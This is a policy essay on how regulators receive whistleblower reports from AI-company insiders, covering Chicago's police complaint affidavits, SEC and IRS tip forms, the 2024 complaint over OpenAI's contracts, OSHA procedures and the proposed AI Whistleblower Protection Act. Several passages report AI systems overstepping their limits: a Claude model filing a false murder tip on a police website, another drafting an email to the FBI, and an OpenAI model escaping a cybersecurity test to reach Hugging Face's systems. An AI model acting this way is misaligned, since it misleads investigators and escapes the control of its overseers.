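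Investigators hardly used the procedure. The Inspector General, the city's internal watchdog, counted 98 requests between February 2005 and December 2018, when the city opened more than 100,000 investigations. Nearly two thirds of the requests came in 2016 or later. Of the 3,678 cases opened in 2017 and 2018 that had reached a final outcome, investigators had closed 2,290, or 62.3%, for lack of an affidavit. That percentage excludes pending cases and those closed for administrative reasons, such as a complaint about someone who was not a current police employee. Investigators closed about 27% of all cases opened in those two years for lack of an affidavit.

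To see what these closures had missed, the Inspector General's staff read a random sample of 183 files.

| Finding | Files | Share of sample |
|---|---|---|
| Enough objective evidence to request an override | 5 | 3% |
| Inadequate preliminary investigation | 39 | 21% |
| Affidavit not needed, or wrong type of closure | 3 | 2% |
| No problem found | 136 | 74% |

The 3% covers only evidence that was already in the file. In the 39 poorly investigated cases, nobody had collected evidence that existed or probably existed, so it was impossible to tell from the file whether the complaint qualified. In one, a woman said officers had failed to arrest her boyfriend for battering her. The sergeant handling the complaint never obtained the officers' body camera video. The Inspector General's staff did, and found that it supported her account. The office warned against applying the sample's percentages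 to all closed cases, because the facts varied so much.

Some affidavits were missing because of how investigators handled the complaints. One investigator told a Black man who had alleged racial bias that the video showed the officers behaving professionally, although it covered only part of the encounter. The man soon ended the call, and the investigator could not reach him again. In 26 of the sampled files, investigators knew of a witness or a complainant who was not the victim, but only seven of those files showed that they had offered that person the chance to sign an affidavit.

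Investigators sustained at least one allegation in 47.1% of cases that went ahead on an override, compared with 11.6% of cases that had an affidavit or did not need one. Overrides required supporting evidence and a second agency's approval, so a higher rate is expected and does not show that unsworn complaints are usually better. It does suggest that checking for evidence can keep out weak complaints without an oath.

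Lawsuits are stronger evidence that the affidavit rule lost serious complaints. Of the finished cases linked to a civil lawsuit, investigators closed 73.5% for lack of an affidavit, a higher rate than for cases overall. Many people in these cases were prepared to sue the city, but they and their lawyers routinely refused to give statements to disciplinary investigators while the lawsuit was pending.

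The US Justice Department had reported the same problem in January 2017, after investigating the Chicago police. It found that in most lawsuits that ended in a significant settlement or verdict for the victim, the city had closed its own misconduct investigation because there was no affidavit. A settlement does not prove that an officer did wrong, but the city had paid large sums on these claims. The department called the affidavit rule a "tremendous disincentive" to people with legitimate complaints and concluded that it kept serious misconduct hidden.

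The Chicago Office of Inspector General checked on progress in January 2025. According to its *Public Safety Section Annual Report 2025*, both agencies now recorded what evidence they had looked for and why they had not sought an override. COPA had begun to accept some court documents in place of an affidavit, but the police department had not. Neither had clear instructions for contacting victims again after a lawsuit ended, so the city could still pay for misconduct that nobody had fully investigated.

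An AI regulator with an override could use it for the test report, because the evaluator's two messages can be verified and might justify an investigation without an oath. Gathering more evidence would be harder. Chicago's investigators could ask other city agencies for body camera video and emergency call records, but an AI regulator would need the power to demand a company's records before it had a sworn complaint.

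### The unions' case for the oath

The police unions' main concern was harassment. Officers stop and arrest people, some of whom may want revenge, and a complaint can lead to discipline. The unions representing sergeants, lieutenants and captains defended the existing rules when their contracts went to arbitration. In the 2020 award, published by the Illinois Labor Relations Board, arbitrator George Roumell quoted his own 1993 opinion, in which he wrote that the contractual ban on most anonymous complaints existed to prevent harassment, and that relying on such complaints denied officers the right to confront their accusers.

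The right to confront an accuser is a reason to require a name, but not to require an oath as well. The concern about harassment supports an oath more directly, because of the threat of perjury. However, requiring the agency to find independent evidence before it goes further, as the override does, also gives officers some protection.

The city wanted to extend the override to anonymous complaints. It cited a mayoral task force, which had found that more and more cities were accepting them and concluded that the harm of forbidding them far outweighed the benefits. It also cited the Justice Department, which had pointed to a code of silence within the police and a potential fear of retaliation, particularly for officers reporting colleagues. An anonymous tip had led to the release of video of a Chicago officer shooting a teenager, Laquan McDonald.

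The city won, and the Chicago Mayor's Office's *Mayor Lightfoot Announces Historic Accountability and Transparency Reforms* (2020) explains that investigators could now pursue anonymous complaints against these supervisors. The award also barred the city from naming a complainant to an accused supervisor until investigators had interviewed the supervisor. An AI regulator could borrow that rule, which still lets the accused learn the name but leaves less time to pressure the complainant.

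### The 2021 law and what the contracts kept

Under current Illinois law, people filing a complaint against a police officer no longer have to support it with an affidavit or any other legal document. The change took effect on July 1, 2021, and covers union contracts made after that date.

The supervisors' older contracts kept the affidavit requirement. In May 2024, COPA's *General FAQs* still stated that complaints against ordinary officers did not need an affidavit, but that those against sergeants, lieutenants and captains did, with the override as a fallback.

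Comparing complaints before and after July 2021 would test the oath more directly than Ba's study does, but other changes make the outcomes hard to compare. Between July 2023 and January 2024, COPA closed 654 complaints more than 18 months old without deciding whether the officers should face discipline, according to WTTW News' *Agency Charged With Probing Chicago Police Department Misconduct Created ‘Vacuum of Accountability’* (2026). The Inspector General criticised COPA for breaking its own rules. COPA (2024) defended the closures as a way to free staff for major cases before a new union contract imposed an 18-month limit on investigations. The closures would distort any count of how many complaints succeeded, though there is no evidence that dropping the affidavit caused the backlog.

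### How far the evidence applies to AI insiders

Ba's study measures the effect of travel distance much better than the effect of fear of perjury, because the oath stayed the same when the office moved and only the distance changed. An AI regulator that accepted sworn statements online would remove nearly all of the travel burden that Ba measured, but people might still be afraid to swear the oath.

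Applying the simulation's increases to the signing rates that Ba observed suggests that roughly 45% of serious complaints and 57% of service complaints would remain unsigned even if nobody had to travel to sign. Fear of perjury or of the police could account for some of these, but sergeants told the Inspector General that some complainants only wanted to vent. Other people had lawyers who advised silence or investigators who never properly followed up. The data do not separate these reasons, so nobody can use them to estimate how many people the oath itself deterred.

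The complainants were also members of the public. Some had good reason to fear the police, but they did not work for the officers they accused. Ba values a completed complaint at a few hours' pay, and the evaluator has far more than that at stake. But Ba also found that distance discouraged people less when the allegation was serious, and someone who believes that a dangerous model is in public use may be willing to risk a great deal.

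In Chicago, the closest counterparts to the evaluator were police employees who reported their colleagues. The rule exempted them from the affidavit, so its effect on other complainants is weak evidence of how many insiders would refuse to swear one.

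## The Securities and Exchange Commission's tip form and the complaint about OpenAI's contracts

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can act on a tip from anyone and requires an oath mainly from people who want a reward, whereas Chicago's investigators needed one to finish most cases. Under the Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 financial reform law, whistleblowers whose information leads to an enforcement action with monetary sanctions of more than $1 million can receive 10% to 30% of what the SEC collects.

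### Form TCR

Whistleblowers report to the SEC using Form TCR, which stands for "tip, complaint or referral". Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), they can file it online, by mail or by fax. According to Zuckerman Law's *SEC Whistleblower Tips*, the form has separate sections for the whistleblower's identity, lawyer and eligibility for an award.

The Code of Federal Regulations (2022) requires filers seeking an award to declare under penalty of perjury that their information is true and correct to the best of their knowledge and belief. This allows the evaluator in the test report to swear to a belief, as the FEC's oath does and Chicago's does not. The SEC (2010) proposed the declaration to deter false submissions.

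Whistleblowers can easily lose an award through a filing mistake. The online form asks whether they are filing under the whistleblower programme, and *Can I File an SEC TCR by Myself*, a law firm's guide, warns that anyone who wants an award must answer yes. Someone who first gives the SEC information informally has 30 days to submit the form and declaration. The SEC excuses lateness only if the person filed within 30 days of learning about the requirement or hiring a lawyer, whichever came first, and would clearly have qualified otherwise.

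An award also requires original information, which must come from the whistleblower's own knowledge or analysis and be new to the SEC. The evaluator's messages would probably count. An outsider's analysis of public records can count too, if it reveals something the records do not make obvious.

A safety evaluator might not qualify for an SEC whistleblower award. The SEC generally does not treat information as original if it comes from employees whose main job is compliance or internal audit, and a company could argue that checking models against its safety framework is compliance work. The exclusion has exceptions, including one for employees who reported the problem internally at least 120 days earlier, but a dangerous model could do a lot of harm in that time. The evaluator could still report immediately and give up the award.

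The information must also be specific, credible and timely enough to prompt an investigation, or contribute significantly to one already under way. A tip that gives the model's name, its release date and the wording of the two messages might be specific enough, but "The company cuts corners on safety" would not. The SEC applies this test when it decides on an award, often years later, so staff can still follow up a weaker tip.

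### Anonymous filing through a lawyer

An anonymous whistleblower who wants an award needs a lawyer. The whistleblower signs the form and gives it to the lawyer, who checks the person's identity, files the information without the name, and keeps the signed original. The National Law Review explains that the lawyer must have the client's consent to name them if the SEC suspects a deliberate lie. The SEC must also learn the whistleblower's identity before it pays an award.

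This arrangement solves a problem CalPrivacy has with anonymous complaints, because SEC staff can ask the lawyer questions. It also lets the whistleblower make a sworn statement without giving the agency a name at the start. The lawyer can warn the client if a document would reveal who supplied it.

However, the whistleblower has to find a lawyer willing to take the case. Many whistleblower lawyers work for a share of the award, which gives them a reason to prefer tips likely to produce large penalties. Suppose a tip has a one-in-20 chance of leading to a $3 million penalty, the whistleblower gets 20% of the penalty, and the lawyer gets a third of that award. The lawyer's expected fee is 0.05 × $3 million × 0.2 × 1/3, or $10,000, which would pay for very little work on a technical case. A warning about a serious danger may earn a lawyer no more than that if the likely penalty is small. The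 evaluator might need to pay for legal help or find someone who offers it for free.

People who do not want an award can send the SEC an anonymous tip without a lawyer. Most filing defects therefore cost the reporter award money but do not prevent an investigation.

| Defect | Can the SEC still investigate? | What the reporter loses |
|---|---|---|
| No sworn declaration | Yes | The award |
| Anonymous, with no lawyer | Yes | The award |
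| Sent only after the SEC asked the reporter about the subject | Yes | The award |
| Sanctions of $1 million or less | Yes | The award |
| Unreasonable delay | Yes, unless the legal time limit has passed | Usually part of the award |
| Too vague to follow up | In theory | The award and probably any investigation |
| No possible breach of securities law | No | The award and any investigation |

The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) records final orders refusing awards to 275 people. It lists common reasons, such as information that staff never used, but does not give the number of refusals for each. It also reports that the SEC reduced eight awards because the whistleblower had waited too long and four because the whistleblower had taken part in the misconduct or profited from it.

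### The tax authority's Form 211

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, also pays for information. Claimants must sign Form 211 under penalty of perjury and cannot file it anonymously, even through a lawyer. As at the SEC, these are conditions of the reward, and people who don't want one can report tax fraud anonymously on a different form.

The IRS may reject an incomplete claim or give the claimant a chance to complete it. It has been less strict than the SEC about whether the form must come first. In 2015 the US Tax Court held that whistleblowers who had given the IRS their information before filing Form 211 could still seek an award.

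The IRS's annual reports have grouped closed claims by reason, but one category combines allegations that are not specific, not credible or speculative. The figure for that category does not show how many claims failed only because they were vague, or how many claimants could have supplied the missing details if asked. Neither agency's statistics therefore show how many true reports it has lost because of a defect in its form.

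### The complaint about OpenAI's agreements

In July 2024, the public learned that one or more anonymous whistleblowers had filed an SEC complaint about OpenAI's employee contracts. The contracts blocked staff from taking AI safety concerns to federal regulators, according to *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), a press release from the whistleblower law firm Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto. The whistleblowers' side had also written to the SEC's chair on July 1 to ask for an investigation. ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* reports that Senator Chuck Grassley's office shared a copy of that letter with the press.

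The letter made four main allegations:

- OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses, which forbid criticism of the company, made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC.
- Employees needed the company's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities.
- Employees had to keep the agreements themselves confidential.
- Employees had to give up payments that Congress had created to reward whistleblowers.

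The complaint relied on SEC Rule 21F-17, which forbids anyone to impede a person from contacting SEC staff about a possible securities violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The SEC brought a record 11 cases under the rule in fiscal 2024, according to Mondaq's *Top Takeaways From The Annual Report On The SEC's Whistleblower Program* (2024). It has also applied the rule to privately held companies, so OpenAI's lack of publicly traded shares did not exempt it.

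The SEC does not have to prove that a contract silenced anyone. In its first such case, in 2015, it penalised the engineering contractor KBR over the wording of a confidentiality statement, although it knew of no employee the statement had stopped from reporting. KBR had agreed to change the wording and to inform employees who had signed it. The whistleblowers' lawyers cited that case to argue that the SEC should act even if OpenAI was already fixing its agreements.

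The complaint was unusually well suited to anonymous filing. The whistleblowers attached the agreements, so SEC staff could compare the text with the rule without trusting the sender. Many employees had presumably signed similar terms, so a copy would not identify the sender. The test report has neither advantage, because its two messages need interpretation and few people may have received them.

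OpenAI had begun changing its exit terms before the letter. In May 2024, after press reports that departing employees could lose their vested shares if they refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement, the company told former employees that it would not cancel those shares. It also released most former employees from the non-disparagement terms. In July it responded to the complaint by citing those changes and said its whistleblower policy safeguarded employees' right to make protected disclosures. The changes to the non-disparagement terms did not by themselves resolve the allegation that employees needed consent to speak to the government.

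On August 1, Grassley (2024) asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, whether the company had removed the restrictive provisions, and requested copies of any new agreements. The senator also asked how many employees had sought permission since 2023 to give information to federal authorities, and whether OpenAI had granted it. An answer of zero would be hard to interpret, because it could mean that employees had nothing to report or that they didn't want the company to know they were considering a report.

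No SEC enforcement action over the agreements has become public. The SEC usually keeps its investigations confidential, so the lack of public action doesn't show whether staff investigated and found no violation, are still investigating, or never pursued the complaint.

Grassley's letter also cited a *Washington Post* report that OpenAI had rushed safety tests of its model GPT-4o to meet a launch date. That concern is much closer to the test report. But the SEC, which has a rule against contracts that impede whistleblowers, has no rule on how long a company must test a model. The whistleblowers' lawyers tried to narrow this gap by citing President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which they read as requiring agencies to enforce existing laws in this field. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

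### When a safety problem becomes a securities violation

Gesmer Updegrove's *SEC Warns AI Companies Over Misleading Disclosures* (2026) explains that securities law allows companies to take enormous risks but not to mislead investors about them. Releasing a dangerous model is not in itself a violation, but it can become part of one if the company told investors that the model had a safeguard it lacked, or omitted a fact whose absence made its other statements misleading.

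The false or missing information must also be material, which roughly means that a reasonable investor would probably have considered it important. The US Supreme Court has weighed an uncertain event's probability against its size. By that reasoning, a 1% chance of an accident costing the company $50 billion could matter to investors about as much as a certain loss of $500 million. But this calculation concerns the value of the investment, so harm to other people counts only to the extent that it would hurt the company, for example through lawsuits, new regulation or lost customers.

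Private companies cannot lie to investors either. Legal 500's *Three New SEC Cases Show Continued Scrutiny Of AI-washing Claims* (2026) describes a settled case against GenesisAI, a start-up that the SEC accused of inventing a customer waitlist for its marketplace of AI models. In the other two cases, the SEC alleged that supposed AI trading platforms were scams. The alleged lies were about money and technical capability, and none of the cases was based on a missing safeguard.

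Going public adds many more statements for an insider to check. SpaceX, the rocket company that owns the AI developer xAI, had filed for its 2026 stock market listing by May (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Maybe me too’*). Anthropic filed in October. A company selling shares to the public must describe its business and main risks in a registration statement, and investors can sue over material falsehoods in it without proving that the company meant to deceive them. After listing, the company must publish regular reports certified by its chief executive and chief financial officer.

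An evaluator at a private company may never see what executives told investors in a funding round, but one at a listed company can download its public filings and compare them with internal messages. If a filing states that the company applies its safety framework before every release, and the messages show that it knowingly skipped a required safeguard, the evaluator has a specific statement to challenge.

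Companies' lawyers write these passages cautiously, so a filing may promise only "reasonable" safeguards and warn that they could fail. But a warning can mislead if it describes something that has already happened as only a possibility, and US courts have allowed lawsuits on that basis. The evaluator could argue that it is misleading for a company to warn that safeguards "may" be missing when it knows that one is.

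The SEC's current interest in AI companies has more to do with money. Its enforcement director, David Woodcock, told Reuters that the agency was examining their disclosures (Prentice, 2026, *US SEC’s top cop says agency is monitoring AI corporate disclosures*). Investors were worried about a possible AI bubble and circular deals, in which AI companies and their suppliers fund one another. The agency already has reason to read these disclosures closely, but staff who receive a safety tip might first look in it for evidence about revenue.

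### Tip counts and two prolific filers

The SEC received about 26,000 whistleblower tips in fiscal 2026, which ended on September 30, according to National Law Review's *2026 SEC Enforcement Results* (2026). It awarded more than $158 million to 65 people. *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026) puts the previous year's awards at $60 million.

In fiscal 2025, two individuals sent about 12,000 of the roughly 27,000 tips the SEC received, or 44%. The same two sent more than half of the previous year's tips.

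| Fiscal year | Tips received | From the two individuals | From everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 18,354 | nearly 7,000 | about 11,400 |
| 2024 | 24,980 | over 14,000 | under 11,000 |
| 2025 | about 27,000 | about 12,000 | about 15,000 |

Tips from everyone else followed a different pattern from the total. They fell slightly in 2024, when the total rose by more than a third, then rose by more than a third in 2025, when the total grew by only about 8%.

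Mondaq warns that these mass submissions divert resources from investigating real fraud. The submissions are probably the best evidence in the SEC's figures for stricter filing rules, but the SEC already knows that two people sent them, so anonymity is not the problem. The SEC's annual report does not show whether the two swore to their tips. The SEC could limit the number of tips from one account or group that account's tips for a single reviewer, and neither measure would affect an insider who files once.

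The SEC can permanently bar people from the award programme if they make three or more frivolous award claims. It barred five people in fiscal 2025. To apply this penalty, the SEC has to recognise a repeat filer, which an agency could also do if the filer used a persistent pseudonym. The penalty may not deter someone who sends thousands of tips without applying for money.

Staff time at the SEC is still limited. The agency brought 348 enforcement actions in fiscal 2026, down 56% from three years earlier and the fewest in more than three decades. The SEC (2026) presented the decline as a shift in focus to serious violations. The number of actions does not show how many of that year's tips led to enforcement, since cases can take years and many do not begin with a tip. But an agency that brings fewer cases may be less likely to take on an unfamiliar one about AI safeguards.

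### Tips that AI systems write or send

AI gives agencies another reason to consider identity checks and oaths, because a plausible tip now takes almost no effort to produce. *SEC, CFTC Whistleblower Awards Rebound From 2025 Lows* (Jarvis, 2026) reports that whistleblower lawyers said AI was causing a surge of tips, though they thought some might become compelling cases. The SEC's total number of tips fell slightly in fiscal 2026, but a drop in mass filing could hide a surge, and law firms may be turning away many AI-assisted tips before they reach the agency.

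The growth is clearer under the False Claims Act, which lets private individuals sue on the government's behalf over fraud against it and keep part of the money recovered. *With Data And AI, Whistleblowers Set Off An FCA Tidal Wave* (Bantz, 2026) describes a flood of complaints from people using AI to search public data for possible cases. Experts warned that more companies would face potentially false allegations.

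These lawsuits generally need a lawyer, who must sign the complaint and can face penalties for making baseless claims, but people filed a flood of them anyway. Rewards probably explain much of it, and experts expect a similar problem with a new federal programme that pays for tips leading to criminal fraud charges, according to Law360's *Whistleblower 'Gold Rush' Might Strain DOJ, Experts Warn*. When money attracts weak claims, requiring a lawyer's signature may do little to discourage people who think a computer has found them a case.

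An oath also does little to catch AI's mistakes, because someone who trusts an AI-written account may not know that part of it is invented. A better form could ask which facts the reporter witnessed, which came from documents and which from an AI tool's analysis.

The false tip sent to Philadelphia police on July 18, 2026 is a different problem, because nobody decided to send it. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 model submitted a form on a police website about unsolved murders, writing that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that the model was making up example tasks and carrying them out on randomly selected web pages.

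Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts or enter personal data, but had not forbidden it to submit forms. Requiring a name or an account might therefore have stopped this tip, if the model followed its instructions. A model with different instructions could have entered a false name or ticked a box to swear an oath.

The threat of prosecution would not have deterred the model either. Pennsylvania's offence of making a false report applies to "a person" who knows the information is false, as CNA's *Anthropic AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia police website* (2026) points out. Prosecutors would have needed to find a human who knew what the model was doing, but Anthropic told police it discovered the incident only on September 28.

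The tip did no harm, even without an oath requirement, because the police system flagged it as spam and it never reached homicide investigators. Officials did not explain why it was flagged, so the filter may have caught it by design or by luck. A real witness who was afraid to give details might write something just as vague, and police should know how often the filter discards those messages.

The company running an AI system can also stop a report before it is sent. In an earlier Anthropic experiment, a Claude model ran a small vending business and drafted an email to the FBI about a $2 fee charged after it had closed the business. BGR's *An AI Chatbot Tried To Contact The FBI* reports that the email never reached the FBI because staff were monitoring outgoing messages.

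Agencies therefore have good reason to check that a human is behind a report, but they can do so without demanding a legal name. They could send a code to an email address created for the purpose, or ask a follow-up question that requires knowledge of the workplace. Capable AI agents can use email too, so the code would mainly stop accidents and crude automation. The SEC's use of lawyers is a stronger check, because a professional confirms who the whistleblower is without the agency seeing a name. Requiring a lawyer would make sense for awards and for channels under heavy automated attack, but requiring one before an agency reads any safety warning would exclude insiders who cannot find a lawyer in time.

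### The test report at the SEC

The evaluator could complete Form TCR without naming the manager who ordered the release. A lawyer could file it anonymously for the evaluator. As with CalPrivacy, the lawyer could describe the two messages before deciding whether to hand over copies.

The larger difficulty is finding a statement to investors that the messages appear to contradict. The report should explain why the safeguard mattered to the company's value, perhaps because a large customer required it or because an accident could bring expensive lawsuits. The company could answer that its framework is ambiguous and that the omission was too minor for investors to care about.

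If no such statement exists, the SEC probably has no case about the model, however dangerous it is. The evaluator might still have a case if the company's contracts required employees to get its permission before contacting the SEC, because the agency could enforce Rule 21F-17 without deciding whether the model was safe. Enforcement could make it easier for other employees to come forward, but it would not restore the safeguard.

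Even a successful disclosure case might not restore the safeguard. The SEC could penalise the company for misleading investors and require accurate statements in future, but the company could then tell investors that the model lacks the safeguard and keep selling the model.

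## Labor agencies and the proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

A worker who warns of a danger and then loses their job may have to file both a safety complaint, to get an agency to deal with the danger, and a retaliation claim, to get the punishment undone. In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the Labor Department's workplace safety agency, takes both under separate rules.

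Treating a hazard report as only a retaliation complaint can leave workers in danger. In 1974 a worker who had lost a job at a plant making the insecticide Kepone in Hopewell, Virginia, complained to OSHA. The agency handled the complaint as a retaliation case and did not inspect the plant. The following year, doctors found that many of the plant's workers had been poisoned.

Neither filing suits an AI worker who wants to report a dangerous model. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill before Congress, would give such workers a retaliation claim but would not assign any agency to receive their warnings.

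### Formal and informal safety complaints

OSHA will normally inspect a workplace if it receives a formal complaint and finds reasonable grounds to believe it. A formal complaint must:

- be in writing;
- carry the signature of a current employee or an employees' representative, such as a union;
- describe the problem with "reasonable particularity", which in practice means enough detail for an inspector to know what to look for and where;
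- allege an imminent danger, or a breach of a safety standard that threatens physical harm.

OSHA does not require an oath, but knowingly lying in a signed complaint is a crime under the workplace safety law. If the agency decides not to inspect, it must tell the filer in writing. If it does inspect, it gives the employer a copy of the complaint by the time the inspection begins, but removes the filer's name on request. By contrast, the Federal Election Commission sends the accused the complaint, including the filer's name, before deciding whether to investigate.

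Any other safety complaint is informal, including a phone call, an anonymous note or a signed letter from a former employee. OSHA usually responds without inspecting. It describes the alleged hazard to the employer, which has five working days to report what it found and fixed. If OSHA knows who complained, it shares the employer's answer with that person, who can dispute it. OSHA can still inspect if the hazard is serious enough or the answer is inadequate.

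OSHA's informal procedure works well for a missing machine guard, because the employer can send a photograph of the new one. An AI company's assurance that a model has adequate safeguards would be much harder to check from a letter. An AI regulator that copied the procedure would need to ask for test results and have staff who could understand them.

Comparing how often inspections find violations does not reliably show whether formal complaints to OSHA are more accurate than informal ones, because OSHA chooses which informal complaints to inspect. Suppose it receives 100 of each kind, and 50 of the formal complaints and 30 of the informal ones are correct. It inspects all the formal complaints and finds violations in 50% of cases. It inspects only the 20 most alarming informal complaints and finds violations in 14, or 70%. The informal complaints look more accurate, although fewer of them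 were correct. Inspectors may also find violations that nobody complained about, which raises both percentages.

A fair comparison of formal and informal complaints would require OSHA to inspect a random sample of the informal ones it normally handles by letter. Even then, the signature on a formal complaint might not explain any difference, because only current employees and their representatives can file one, and they may know more about present conditions than other people do.

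### Claims of retaliation

Filing a retaliation claim is easy. OSHA enforces more than 20 whistleblower laws and accepts claims by phone or in writing, with no special form and no oath. Staff can interview the worker to fill in missing facts. Under the airline safety law, whose procedure the AI bill would borrow, the worker's account must suggest that:

- the worker did something the law protects, such as reporting a danger;
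- the employer knew or suspected it;
- the employer punished the worker;
- the report contributed to the punishment, which close timing can be enough to suggest.

A worker who reported anonymously can find it hard to show that the employer knew who made the report. A company might work out from two leaked messages who sent them, dismiss that person for "poor performance" and deny having suspected anything. An anonymous reporter may therefore want to keep dated proof that they made the report.

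The deadlines are much stricter than the rules on form. A worker has 30 days from the punishment to file under the general workplace safety law, 90 under the airline law and 180 under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects people who report fraud at listed companies. Someone who has just lost a job may miss the 30-day deadline while looking for another job or a lawyer. OSHA can excuse a late filing in some circumstances, such as when the worker filed the same claim on time with the wrong agency.

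Most claims still fail. Dismissal is the most common outcome, and OSHA formally upholds only a small percentage of claims. Many more end in settlements, so the share upheld understates how many workers get some relief. Investigations also often take far longer than the 60 or 90 days these laws typically allow.

Rules on who may file can defeat a large share of claims before anyone considers what happened. In 2010, Senators Patrick Leahy and Chuck Grassley objected that the Labor Department had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 Sarbanes-Oxley whistleblower cases. According to *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026), many of those workers lost because their employer was a private subsidiary of a listed company. Congress amended the law that year to cover subsidiaries.

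### Edelman and the late oath

Discrimination claims go to a different agency, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, and must be made under oath. The Supreme Court's 2002 decision in *Edelman v. Lynchburg College* allows workers to swear to a charge after the filing deadline if they submitted it on time. Edelman wrote to the commission 161 days after the college denied him tenure, within the 300-day limit, but did not swear to the charge until day 313.

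One part of the discrimination statute requires a charge to be under oath, and another sets the time limit for filing it. The time limit guards against stale claims and the oath against careless ones, so the Court saw no reason to make workers swear to the charge by the filing deadline.

The Court did not decide whether Edelman's letter was a charge. The commission had not treated it as one, and had not sent the college the notice the law requires within ten days of a charge. An appeals court later accepted the letter. A right to add an oath is of little use if the agency files the original letter as general correspondence. An AI regulator could avoid this problem by acknowledging every report, telling the sender what is missing and setting a deadline for supplying it.

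### What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act covers

Senator Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025 with three Democratic and two Republican co-sponsors. It follows a long American practice of protecting whistleblowers one sector at a time. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* traces this practice through laws for nuclear energy in 1978, the federal government in 1989 and later the airlines.

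The text of U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) protects current and former employees and independent contractors. It would forbid employers to dismiss, demote, threaten, blacklist or otherwise punish them for reporting any of the following:

- a security lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI technology;
- a violation of federal law related to the development, deployment or use of AI;
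- a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.

The rule on security lapses has a lower threshold than the rule on dangers. An evaluator who thinks a leading model could help criminals attack a hospital has to show that the harm would be substantial, but an engineer who notices that an outsider could potentially copy the same model does not have to show that the theft would cause substantial harm.

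The reporter only has to "reasonably believe" that the conduct fits one of these categories. The phrase "substantial and specific danger" comes from the law protecting federal employees. Courts applying that law have considered how likely the harm is, how soon it may happen and how serious it would be. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) argue in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that the standard does not require a catastrophe and is considerably broader than the threshold in California's frontier AI law.

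One example is an OpenAI model that broke out of a cybersecurity test in 2026 and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It is unclear whether current law would have protected an employee who foresaw this and warned the government. To qualify for protection under the proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act, the employee could point to a specific weakness in the test environment and a specific kind of attack. A general fear that AI is developing too fast would be much less likely to qualify.

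Workers could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the Attorney General, any member or committee of Congress, a supervisor, or a colleague they reasonably believe has the authority to deal with the problem. The bill does not require them to sign a form, swear an oath, identify the person responsible or supply documents. It does not protect reports to journalists or the public.

Under the bill, companies could not use employment contracts or compulsory arbitration to take these rights away. The bill offers no reward, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), so workers who want one would have to apply to programmes such as the Securities and Exchange Commission's.

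### The route from the Labor Department to court

A worker who suffered retaliation would first file a complaint with the Labor Department. The bill would require the department to notify everyone named in the complaint, including the employer. If the department had not reached a final decision after 180 days, the worker could sue in federal court and ask for a jury, unless the worker had delayed the case in bad faith.

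The airline procedure makes a worker's case considerably easier to prove. The worker needs to show only that the report was a contributing factor in the employer's action against them. The employer must then show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report. A worker who wins would get the job back, twice the lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs.

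Under the bill, a worker must go to the Labor Department before suing. The bill sets no separate deadline for that step, so the airline law's 90 days would apply. The longer periods reported elsewhere apply to lawsuits. Legal 500 describes a six-year period for filing a claim, and Gitau and colleagues also list six years as the bill's limit, with an alternative of three years from discovering the relevant facts.

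Under the airline procedure, a worker who brings a frivolous or bad-faith claim may have to pay up to $1,000 of the employer's legal fees. Like the larger penalty that Casey and Niblett favour, this falls only on people with bad claims. The sum would be minor for someone on an AI engineer's salary, but it is also unlikely to deter a worker with a good case.

### Who would read the safety report

The bill would give workers a remedy if they are punished for reporting safety concerns, but it would not create an office, hotline or procedure for receiving those reports. It would protect a worker who writes to a regulator, but the regulator would not have to read the letter or reply, and might have no power over AI models. If a worker were fired for reporting, the Labor Department would investigate the dismissal and could finish without establishing whether the model was dangerous.

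LawAI recommends that any federal law include a formal reporting process, and notes that existing laws for railroads and trucking often direct an agency to create one. A dedicated office could handle company secrets securely. If the law protected only reports sent to that office, companies would have less reason to fear that a broad law would spread their secrets through the government. But workers could then lose protection by writing to their senator, so the law would need to excuse honest mistakes about where to send a report.

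Ganz and Koch stress that whistleblower protection also requires an agency with the power to act on what it learns and staff with enough technical expertise to judge it. They also want agencies to publish how many reports they receive, how long they take to process and what happens to them. Without those figures, Congress could not tell whether a new office was finding dangers or only receiving reports.

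Congress is considering a narrow new reporting system for AI. The House's annual defence bill would set up a programme to track and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the Defense Department, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The programme would not be an obvious place to report a safeguard missing from a commercial chatbot.

Until Congress creates something broader, a member of Congress may be the most useful recipient for a report. Members can question companies publicly, as Grassley did over OpenAI's contracts in 2024, and committees can issue subpoenas. But members have to choose among many causes, and their offices may have no one who can assess a model evaluation.

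### Proposed amendments

Gitau and colleagues support the bill but propose several changes to it. They wrote for the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies, and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment (CARMA), a think tank.

Their most important change would delete the words "failure to appropriately respond". They argue that a worker would otherwise have to establish both a danger and an inadequate response, and that a company could defend itself by pointing to any response, however superficial. This somewhat overstates the burden, since the worker would need only a reasonable belief about each. But an evaluator who reports a danger on the day they discover it cannot yet believe that the company has failed to respond, so the bill could leave the earliest and most useful warning unprotected, unless that warning also concerned a security lapse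 or a breach of federal law.

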